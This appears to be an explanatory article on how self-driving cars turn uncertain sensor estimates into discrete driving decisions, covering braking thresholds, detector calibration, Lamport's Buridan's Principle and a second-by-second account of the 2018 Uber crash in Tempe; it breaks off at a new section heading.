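# Self-driving cars: turning uncertain perception into discrete driving decisions, and why the result is hard to verify

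## How a self-driving car gets from sensor readings to driving actions

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do all the driving while engaged. An ADS needs sensors to measure the surroundings, computers running models trained on recorded driving, and a way to work the brakes, throttle and steering. Most also carry a detailed map. Driver-assistance features, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, do not make a car self-driving, because a person is still the driver. By late 2026, companies in the United States and China were carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

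Sensors measure quantities such as distance, speed and brightness, all with some error. But much of driving consists of yes-or-no decisions. An everyday scene shows how an automated driving system (ADS) gets from these measurements to those decisions.

A car is travelling along a town street at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second). A shape at the roadside 60 metres ahead may be a person about to cross. At this speed, the car will reach it in a little under four seconds.

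### From the sensors to the brakes

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually full public account of one ADS. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and it covers an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The system is old, but Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, describes much the same sequence of steps in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025): sensor data, then objects, then predictions of what other road users will do, then possible paths for the car.

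**Sensing.** Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. An echo from 60 metres away comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second, and many such echoes form a cloud of points, each with a position in space. Radar works similarly with radio waves and is good at measuring speed. Cameras supply colour and fine detail. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for geometry, cameras for street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for velocity and for rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. On Uber's car, the lidar reached a little over 100 metres. The long-range radar reached 180 metres within a 20-degree field of view, and the medium-range radar reached 65 metres within a 90-degree field. All three could in principle have detected an object at 60 metres, though this was near the limit of the medium-range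 radar.

The system also has to work out where the car is. Uber's did this by comparing live sensor readings with a map of kerbs, signs, lane markings and buildings, which staff had made earlier by driving the same route. Up to this point, the ADS has only continuous measurements and has not yet made any discrete decisions.

**Detection.** Perception is the part of the system that estimates from sensor data what is around the car, where it is and how it moves. A learned model draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a label, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a confidence score. For example, a person standing half behind a postbox might get a box 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, the label "pedestrian" and a score of 0.6, though the model isn't necessarily right six times in ten when it gives that score. The box's dimensions and the score are continuous. Whether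 to draw a box and which label to give it are discrete choices, and the label must come from a fixed list. Uber's list was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other".

**Tracking.** A single frame shows where an object is but little about how it is moving, so the system links detections of the same object over time into a track, from which it estimates speed and direction. An accurate estimate takes time. Suppose frames arrive ten times a second and the person steps off the kerb at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. The person moves 14 centimetres between frames. If each measured position may be wrong by 5 centimetres either way, two consecutive frames are compatible with any speed from 0.4 to 2.4 metres per second. Over a full second, the same error leaves a range of only 1.3 to 1.5 metres per second, but by then the car is 15.6 metres closer. Speed and direction are continuous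 quantities, but estimating them depends on a discrete judgement at every frame about whether the new box and the previous one belong to the same object.

**Prediction.** Next the system estimates where the object might go. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, Ramamoorthy (2026) describes a method for predicting another car's movement. The car could be following its lane, changing lane or slowing down, so the method generates a path for each possibility and looks for the one that best fits the car's path so far. Pedestrians are harder to predict because no lane constrains them. For the shape at the roadside, the system might output a 0.7 chance of staying put, 0.2 of crossing and 0.1 of walking off along the pavement.

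Those probabilities are graded, but they cover only a discrete list of paths, and a path missing from the list gets no probability. The list also depends on how the software labels the object. Uber's software assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It could use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept detecting the object and labelling it a pedestrian.

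**Planning.** The ADS's planner chooses a manoeuvre and a path. In the scene it has roughly three options: hold 35 mph (15.6 m/s), ease off, or brake to a stop. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, so stopping within the 60 metres takes 15.6²/120, or about 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is ordinary braking. If the car waits one second before braking, it needs 2.7 m/s², and if it waits two seconds, it needs 4.2 m/s².

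A planner can put off the decision to stop only while the car still has room to stop. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s² per second. Under both caps, a car at 35 mph needs about 28 metres to stop. In the scene, a planner with these caps could therefore put off the decision for about two seconds.

Ramamoorthy describes a planner that works in two passes. The first solves a simplified problem in which some unknowns are continuous quantities, such as speed, and others are whole numbers, typically 0 or 1. It imposes hard limits that require the car to stay on the drivable surface and avoid collisions, up to a certain level of uncertainty about where things are. Progress and comfort are preferences, which the planner may trade against each other and against further reductions in risk. The second pass refines this rough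 answer into a path that fits the way a real car moves. In effect, the planner chooses which side of an obstacle to take in the first pass and mostly refines the curve in the second. The car then drives only the first stretch of the path before the planner starts again with fresh data.

The last step, control, works with continuous values again. A controller converts the planned path and speeds into brake pressure and steering angle, measures how the car responds, and corrects. If the planner selected easing off, the car slows as the next frames come in, and the score for "pedestrian" may rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.3.

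Some developers combine these steps. Tesla uses an end-to-end neural network, which is trained as a whole to turn sensor readings into a path, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Waymo trains its parts together but still represents objects explicitly as an intermediate step, partly so that a separate onboard check can test each path the main model proposes. With any of these designs, the car must still make discrete decisions, such as whether to stop.

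### Choices that have no middle

On one slide, Ramamoorthy describes the problem of a junction with two questions: "Should I enter or not? When?" Most of the discrete choices in driving are likewise about whether to do something and when. The main ones are listed below.

| Choice | What comes in degrees | What a halfway answer would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Yield or go | The gap in the crossing traffic and how fast it is closing | A car at rest across the path of that traffic |
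| Stop or continue | The distance left, and the chance that someone steps out | A car standing on the crossing instead of before it |
| Change lane or stay | The space in the next lane and the speed of the cars there | A car astride the line, blocking both lanes |
| Lane open or closed | How many cones, signs and workers are visible, and where | A car some way inside a work zone |
| Pull over or stop here | The room at the roadside and the seriousness of the fault | A car with its tail out in moving traffic |

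Averaging uncertain evidence works for many quantities, but not for choosing between manoeuvres. If lidar puts an object at 60 metres and radar puts it at 61, a distance in between is a sensible estimate. But if the evidence favours going over waiting at a junction by 0.6 to 0.4, driving six-tenths of the way in leaves the car in a worse position than waiting would have, and probably a worse one than going. Similarly, if a car can pass a fallen branch equally well on the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs into the branch.

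Good drivers often compromise between stopping and driving on, and a self-driving car can do the same. In the roadside scene, it can slow to 25 mph while it gathers more evidence. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so braking at a full 7 m/s² would then take about 9 metres instead of 17, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. Creeping forward at a blind corner is a similar compromise. These measures give the car more time and make a mistake less harmful, but it must still eventually either pass the shape or stop for it. A car that slows for everything that might be a person will also hold up the traffic behind it.

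### Where the system may drive, and who helps it

A test car such as Uber's had an operator on board to step in, but a driverless taxi has no operator. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level, and today's driverless services work at Level 4. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 system handles all aspects of driving without human intervention, but only within specific areas or conditions. No driver has to be ready to take over, so if something fails, the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop.

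A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. For Uber's tests in Tempe, the domain was a set of mapped routes on urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, in most weather but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was acceptable. The weather limit also imposes a discrete cutoff on a continuous quantity, since rain can fall at any intensity and there has to be a point at which it counts as heavy.

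A car's operating domain can also shrink. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another was involved in an incident with highway patrol vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

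Driverless cars can get remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. This exchange can be as discrete as the car's own decisions. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. The NTSB's account is preliminary, but it shows that the car was right to stop and that it drove on because of the agent's answer.

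### The scale of the problem

Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week between April and June 2026, while Tesla's covered 558,000 in their best week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Apollo Go, the largest such service in China, was in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to its owner, Baidu (2026), though it was still testing in a few of those cities, including London and Hong Kong.

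To estimate roughly how often a machine may err, Ramamoorthy assumes that a car makes one decision every two seconds and averages 20 mph. At that rate, Waymo's cars would make about 350 million decisions a week. One error per million decisions would mean about 350 errors a week. Most would presumably be harmless, but a few might involve a person at the side of the road.

The first question is how an ADS turns graded, uncertain estimates into discrete choices, and what goes wrong when it does. The second is how anyone could show that it does this safely. That requires showing that the system meets an exact statement of what it must do (verification), and that the statement and the system are adequate for real roads (validation).

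## Making a yes-or-no decision from a graded estimate

In the roadside scene, the ADS gave the shape a score of 0.6 for "pedestrian" and a 0.2 chance of crossing. A rule must turn such numbers into a decision to brake or not. The simplest rule is to brake when the probability of a hazard exceeds a threshold. Decision theory can be used to set that threshold by comparing the harm of braking unnecessarily with the harm of failing to brake for a real hazard.

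### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the system has one chance to decide whether to brake hard, and the probability of a real hazard is *p*. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_false, which covers the jolt, the delay and the risk that someone runs into the back of the car. Driving on into a real hazard has a much larger cost, C_miss. Suppose also that a correct decision costs nothing. Then braking costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and driving on costs *p* × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

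*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The braking threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed hazard to the harm from needless braking. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the car should brake when a hazard is more likely than not. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the car should brake when the chance of a hazard is one in a thousand.

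Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply the same rule one step earlier, to decide which detections a camera system should keep. They write λ for the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and keep a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). The same formula gives the λ that any threshold implies. Their detection software has a default threshold of 0.25, which would be right if one miss were as bad as three false alarms. The F1 score, a common way of ranking detectors, corresponded in their data to a λ of only about 1.8.

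Those ratios can't be compared directly with 1,000, because later steps can discard a spurious box before it causes any braking. But if the detector discards everything below 0.25, the planner never receives the weak evidence it would need to act at a threshold of 0.001.

When braking would only reduce the harm, C_miss should be the harm that braking would avert. If braking now would avert only half the harm, the threshold doubles to about 0.002. The threshold also rises when a lorry is close behind, because C_false is higher than on an empty road. A single fixed threshold is therefore an approximation at best.

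A car that applied the 0.001 threshold literally would brake hard for almost anyone standing near a kerb. In the roadside scene, the chance of a pedestrian crossing is roughly 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, which is 120 times the threshold. But the car still has 60 metres and can ease off or look again, and the formula covers neither option. It fits best when the only options are braking now and not braking at all.

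### The price of a low threshold

Real hazards are rare, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms are false. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 involves a real hazard, and that the system never misses one but brakes needlessly in 0.1% of harmless encounters. Over 100,000 encounters, it brakes once for a real hazard and about 100 times needlessly, so about 99% of its braking is unnecessary.

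If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless braking, braking is still worthwhile, because 100 needless brakings do a tenth as much harm as the one collision prevented. But if a car had one such encounter per mile, Waymo's fleet, which drives 3.90 million miles a week, would brake needlessly about 3,900 times a week and for a real hazard about 39 times. Reducing needless braking to one for each real hazard would require a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

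The trade-off also depends on needless braking, which drivers call phantom braking, doing little harm, but sometimes it leads to a collision. Zoox, which develops driverless taxis, had two such collisions within a week in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, according to the company's chronology, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it just as a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

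After an investigation, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) concluded that hard braking by cars in Zoox's fleet of 258 had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of them with injuries. Zoox had argued to the agency that the risk was low in both severity and likelihood, but in March 2025 it filed a safety recall for the software, which it had already replaced.

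In June 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of some 695,000 Teslas whose driver-assistance features slowed them unexpectedly. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, a deceleration of between 1.5 m/s² and 8.9 m/s², the upper end being as hard as an emergency stop. Many complaints described sunny roads with shadows across them. NHTSA (2026) identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022, and reports had fallen to three in the first half of 2026. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which isn't possible in a taxi with nobody inside.

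Automatic emergency braking, which works even when a person is driving, has the same problem. In a 2024 document on Honda cars, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to false activations. A later NHTSA file on two other Honda models listed three crashes and eight injuries. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article on the agency's braking rule, truck drivers have described false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend, and some trucks stopped completely in their lane.

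That rule covers both kinds of mistake. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out track tests, at up to 62 mph, in which a car must avoid hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy, along with two tests in which it must not brake falsely. The two false-braking tests can catch a crude fault, but they cannot distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. Missed hazards also remain a problem. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. A manufacturer could reduce the misses by lowering a threshold, but this would cause more phantom braking unless perception also improved.

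### Calibration

The threshold formula requires *p* to be the real frequency of hazards in situations like the present one, but the system has a confidence score instead. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the usual test, in which a detector is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort detections into bins by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the fraction of detections that were correct, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the detections:

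calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |fraction correct_b − average score_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of detections in bin b and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector produces 600 detections with an average score of 0.9, of which 480 (80%) are correct, and 400 with an average score of 0.5, of which 200 (50%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 6%.

Poor calibration can reverse the decision. Suppose the system assigns a hazard probability of 0.0005 to a kind of situation in which the hazard is real one time in 100. The estimate is below the 0.001 threshold, so the car drives on. If needless braking counts as a loss of 1 and a missed hazard as a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 10 for driving on and 0.99 for braking. The car therefore takes the option that is about ten times worse, even though the loss values and the formula are correct.

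Two studies measured calibration for driving in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested one camera detector and one lidar detector on nuScenes, a public set of city driving recordings, and on copies of it with ten kinds of artificial corruption. The study also tried recalibrating the detectors' scores. The most effective standard method, isotonic regression, uses a separate set of labelled examples to learn how often each raw score is right, then replaces the score with that frequency, without ever giving a higher raw score a lower recalibrated score. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The table shows four detectors from the first study, counting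 the recalibrated versions separately, and three from the second.

| Detector | Error in familiar conditions | Error in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, raw scores (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated (same) | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, raw scores (same) | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, recalibrated (same) | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| YOLO11m (Mahin and colleagues) | 2.1% | 1.4–1.9% |
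| Faster R-CNN (same) | 20.2% | 23.7–28.4% |
| DETR (same) | 43.8% | 53.1–57.9% |

The studies used different data and different definitions of a correct detection, so comparisons between them mean little. In the first study, recalibration greatly reduced the error, but the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar when the inputs were corrupted. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the error a little further by measuring how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembled those from training, and adjusting the score to match. When they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for ordinary recalibration.

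Calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports, so it leaves out the people the detector misses. YOLO11m stayed well calibrated everywhere, but Mahin and colleagues found that at night its overall accuracy score fell by 54% and the share of people it detected fell from 55% to 36%.

A threshold as low as 0.001 is also hard to check. Beemelmanns and colleagues evaluated only detections scoring at least 0.05, which is sensible for their purpose but leaves scores fifty times smaller untested. Testing them takes a lot of data, because among 10,000 situations scored at 0.001, a calibrated system should have about 10 real hazards, and chance alone would often make it 7 or 13. A low average error can also hide a larger error near the threshold. Taylor and colleagues fitted a model whose calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on ordinary driving images, but in fog, 17% of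 the detections near its 9.1% cut-off were real. That cut-off is right when a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. At 17%, discarding a detection does as much harm on average as 1.7 false alarms, about twice the harm of keeping it.

Adjusting the threshold to the conditions reduces missed objects but can produce many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set a camera detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. New thresholds for night scenes brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could recover the 11% to 18% of objects that the detector did not report at any usable score.

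### Waiting for more frames

A car rarely has to act on a single frame. It can wait to see whether a detection persists, for example by requiring the object to appear in three of the last five frames. If the detector finds a real object in 90% of frames, and its errors are independent from one frame to the next, the object passes this test 99% of the time. Under the same assumption, a false alarm that appears in 0.1% of frames passes in about one of every 100 million five-frame windows.

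But assuming that errors are independent across frames greatly overstates the benefit of waiting. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, since neither the shadow nor the model has changed. Waiting works well for removing flicker and random noise but does very little to remove persistent mistakes.

Waiting for confirmation also uses up distance. At 35 mph, the car travels 7.8 metres in half a second. In the roadside scene, it has 60 metres available, which is enough room to wait. But suppose someone steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. If the car immediately brakes at 7 m/s², it stops just short of the person. If it waits half a second first, it has about 12 metres left and hits the person at 19 mph. Uber had built a one-second delay of this kind into the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

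A related technique, hysteresis, uses one threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. A thermostat uses it so that the boiler does not fire every few seconds. Suppose the estimated probability of a hazard is 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0011 and 0.0009 in four successive frames. With a single threshold at 0.001, the car brakes, releases, brakes and releases within half a second, which is uncomfortable for the passengers and confusing for the driver behind. If the car starts braking at 0.001 but releases only below 0.0003, it brakes continuously through all four frames.

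Hysteresis matters even more for manoeuvres that are dangerous to abandon. A car that has begun to cross a junction should need much stronger evidence to stop in the middle than it would have needed to wait at the line. With hysteresis, however, the car sometimes brakes for longer than it needs to. Its response also depends on both earlier events and what it currently detects, so tests have to cover sequences of events and not just individual scenes.

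### Buridan's Principle

Confirmation and hysteresis make a decision steadier, but there is an old argument that no mechanism can be sure of deciding in time. It takes its name from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of a donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) gave the argument a mathematical form, which rests on three premises.

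The argument depends mainly on the premise that where a physical system ends up after a given time is a continuous function of where it started, so a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the result. The other premises are that the decision has a deadline and that the acceptable outcomes are discrete, with a gap between them. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. As the starting point moves gradually from one bale to the other, the donkey's position at the deadline must also change without a jump, so for some starting points the donkey is still between the bales at the deadline. Lamport concludes that no mechanism can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time for every input.

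Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing with no gate and then goes when it seems safe. If the train reaches the crossing at noon, a driver who arrives at 11:50 is across well before then, and one who arrives just after noon is still on the near side when the train comes through. If the car's position at noon varies continuously with its arrival time, some arrival time in between puts it on the track at noon. Because the track has width, a small range of arrival times does this. Lamport imagines a driver who starts, hesitates, and moves from brake to accelerator and back.

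A tree in the middle of the road is different because the driver can remove the deadline for choosing a side. A driver who keeps up speed must choose left or right before reaching the tree, so some starting positions lead to a collision. But the driver can instead slow down according to how close the car is going to come to the tree, and stop in front of it if necessary. The car might then stand there for a long time while the driver chooses a side, but it never hits the tree.

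Lamport argues that telling an undecided driver to stop only moves the problem back a step, because the driver must then decide whether the case counts as undecided, which is also a discrete decision on a continuous input. He also disagrees with those who argue that noise solves the problem. He accepts that tiny vibrations make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball arrives at a random position, a vibration is as likely to push it onto the edge as off it.

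The quantum objection is harder to answer because some quantum measurements have only discrete results. An electron's spin, for instance, is always measured as up or down. Lamport considers a device that steers electrons into one of two detectors according to their spin. To get an answer by a deadline, the experimenter must confine the electron to a limited region at the start. Its speed then has no upper limit because of the uncertainty principle, so there is a small chance that it flies between the detectors before the magnet has bent its path enough. Lamport says that he has analyzed only this one device and has no general proof.

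He noted that no experiment can show that a decision would take unlimited time, only that some decisions take much longer than usual. He also considered it unknown whether any real crossing accident had happened this way, because investigators had never looked for that cause.

### What changes in a clocked computer

An ADS runs on digital computers, whose designers have met this problem before. When an outside signal arrives just as a circuit reads it, the circuit may get a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, and some parts of the machine may treat it as 0 and others as 1. Lamport explains that the remedy is to give the circuit a little longer to settle before anything uses the result. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that it is still undecided falls exponentially with the waiting time. If that probability fell tenfold every nanosecond, waiting 20 extra nanoseconds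 would reduce it by a factor of 10²⁰, with no noticeable effect on the car.

The risk of a machine getting stuck between two answers arises where continuous signals become digital, and Lamport gives video input as an example. After that, the computer works with discrete values, and comparing *p* with 0.001 always yields yes or no within a fixed number of clock ticks. So in practice this literal form of the principle is not a serious threat to an ADS.

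The computer avoids the donkey's problem by giving up continuity. A continuous function from a connected range of inputs to a discrete set of outputs must be constant because, as with the donkey, getting from 0 to 1 without a jump would require passing through unavailable values such as 0.5. Any rule that outputs "stop" for some inputs and "go" for others must therefore jump somewhere.

A digital picture of an empty road can be turned into a picture of the same road with a child in it by changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time. No single step is visible to a person. If a deterministic system outputs "go" for the first picture and "stop" for the last, at least one of these steps must change its output, however well the system is trained. A system that randomized its output near the boundary could make the probability of stopping vary more smoothly, but it would sometimes give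 different outputs for the same image.

If the threshold is in the right place and the scores are calibrated, a flip hardly matters, because the two actions have equally good outcomes on average at the boundary. Poor calibration moves the boundary into situations where the choice does matter, and a trivial change in the light may then determine whether the car stops or collides. Repeated flips are harmful even at a well-placed boundary. A planner that makes a new choice ten times a second can go, brake and go again like Lamport's hesitant driver, and end up on the railway track even though each choice took a few milliseconds. Hysteresis is a good remedy if the planner commits while both options are still safe.

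### When slowing down helps

Slowing down also adds an option between hard braking and carrying on. As before, a needless hard braking counts as 1 and a missed hazard as 1,000. If easing off carries a penalty of 0.1 whether or not there is a hazard, and averts nine-tenths of the harm when there is one, its average penalty is 0.1 + 100*p*, compared with 1,000*p* for carrying on and 1 − *p* for braking hard. Easing off has the lowest average penalty when *p* is between about 0.0001 and 0.009. The original threshold of 0.001 falls inside that range, so the car now eases off in the doubtful cases where it previously had to either brake hard, perhaps needlessly, or carry on, perhaps into a hazard.

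Slowing down also delays the deadline, as it does for the driver approaching the tree. In the roadside scene, slowing to 25 mph gives the car time for about 15 more frames.

But at the railway crossing, the car must decide before the train arrives, and slowing down halfway over is worse than either waiting or continuing. The same is true of turning across oncoming traffic. Lamport describes two aircraft on a collision course that can climb, dive or turn, which gives them a continuous range of ways to avoid each other. He shows that if neither can stop, some starting positions must still lead to a collision. A car on a freeway can stop, but with fast traffic close behind it, C_false may be high enough to make stopping the worse choice.

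Extra time also helps little if the evidence does not improve. A car that has stopped short of a parked van still cannot detect a person hidden behind it. A camera may give no better estimate of the depth of water on a flooded road after ten seconds than after one, and if the car then drives in slowly, it has only delayed the mistake.

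## What is lost when the scene is reduced to labels

A braking threshold applies to the probability of a hazard, which comes from a forecast of where each object will go. In many systems, that forecast depends on the object's label. If the label is wrong, the car can measure the object's position correctly for several seconds and still predict the wrong path.

### How a label selects a forecast

Road users move in different ways, so designers give each label a motion model, a rule or learned function that describes how objects of that kind move.

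Suppose an object ahead of a self-driving car, in the lane to its left, is moving sideways towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s. If the system labels the object "pedestrian", it predicts that the object will be 2.8 metres further to the right in two seconds, which probably puts it in front of the car. If the label is "bicycle", the system predicts that the object will travel along its own lane at, say, 5 m/s, so in two seconds it will be 10 metres further up the road and still on the left. If the label is "other" and the system treats such objects as stationary, it predicts no movement. The sensor readings are identical in all three cases, but only the pedestrian forecast gives the car a reason to brake.

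Even a correct label can lead the software to use an unsuitable motion model. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car ran into the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its automated driving system may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo did not disclose how the system had labelled the pickup, but "vehicle" would have been correct, and a model of how vehicles normally move would not fit one being towed backwards at an angle.

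### The Tempe crash, second by second

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018 had both kinds of label problem, and the NTSB published the labels. Just before 10 p.m., the car was heading north at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit, dry road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk.

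If an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using its earlier positions and began again, as though the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Track history | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Starts | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Starts again | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Starts again | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues | Along the lane to the car's left |
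| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, several changes | Starts again at each change | Stationary, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Starts again | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Starts again | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Starts again | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The ADS never labelled the woman a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for people doing so. A person pushing a bicycle is also hard to classify when the software must choose either "pedestrian" or "bicycle".

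A steadier label would not have been enough without a model that accounted for sideways movement. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software could use about a second of track history. It still forecast that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles there.

The recorded speeds show that the car had room to stop while its forecasts were still wrong. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped with a deceleration of 2.7 m/s², not much more than ordinary braking. At 2.5 seconds it had about 48 metres left and needed about 42 to stop under Uber's limits on automatic braking. At 1.2 seconds, when the ADS first judged a collision imminent, it had about 22 metres left, and stopping would have taken at least 8.4 m/s², above Uber's limit of 7.

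The "other" label assigned in between also did some harm. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS treated the woman as a stationary object at the edge of the lane and planned to steer round her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan led towards the place she was about to occupy, and 0.3 seconds later it no longer worked.

The software then held back its braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever a situation called for harder braking than the limits allowed. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. A collision was now unavoidable within the limits, so the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed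 it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour by then, mainly for a planned right turn.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the software, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its ADS was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only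 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system detected an emergency.

Uber's repairs, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes them, went to several of these points:

- The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them in the forecast.
- It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only soften the impact.
- Uber raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s² per second.
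- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while the ADS was driving.

If the ADS had braked immediately at 1.2 seconds under the old limits, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph. With the new, faster build-up rate and the same 7 m/s² maximum, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

Uber also replayed the crash data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. The software also included other changes, so the test can't isolate the effect of keeping the track. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, though by then it was testing at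 no more than 25 mph.

### A collision with the wrong label

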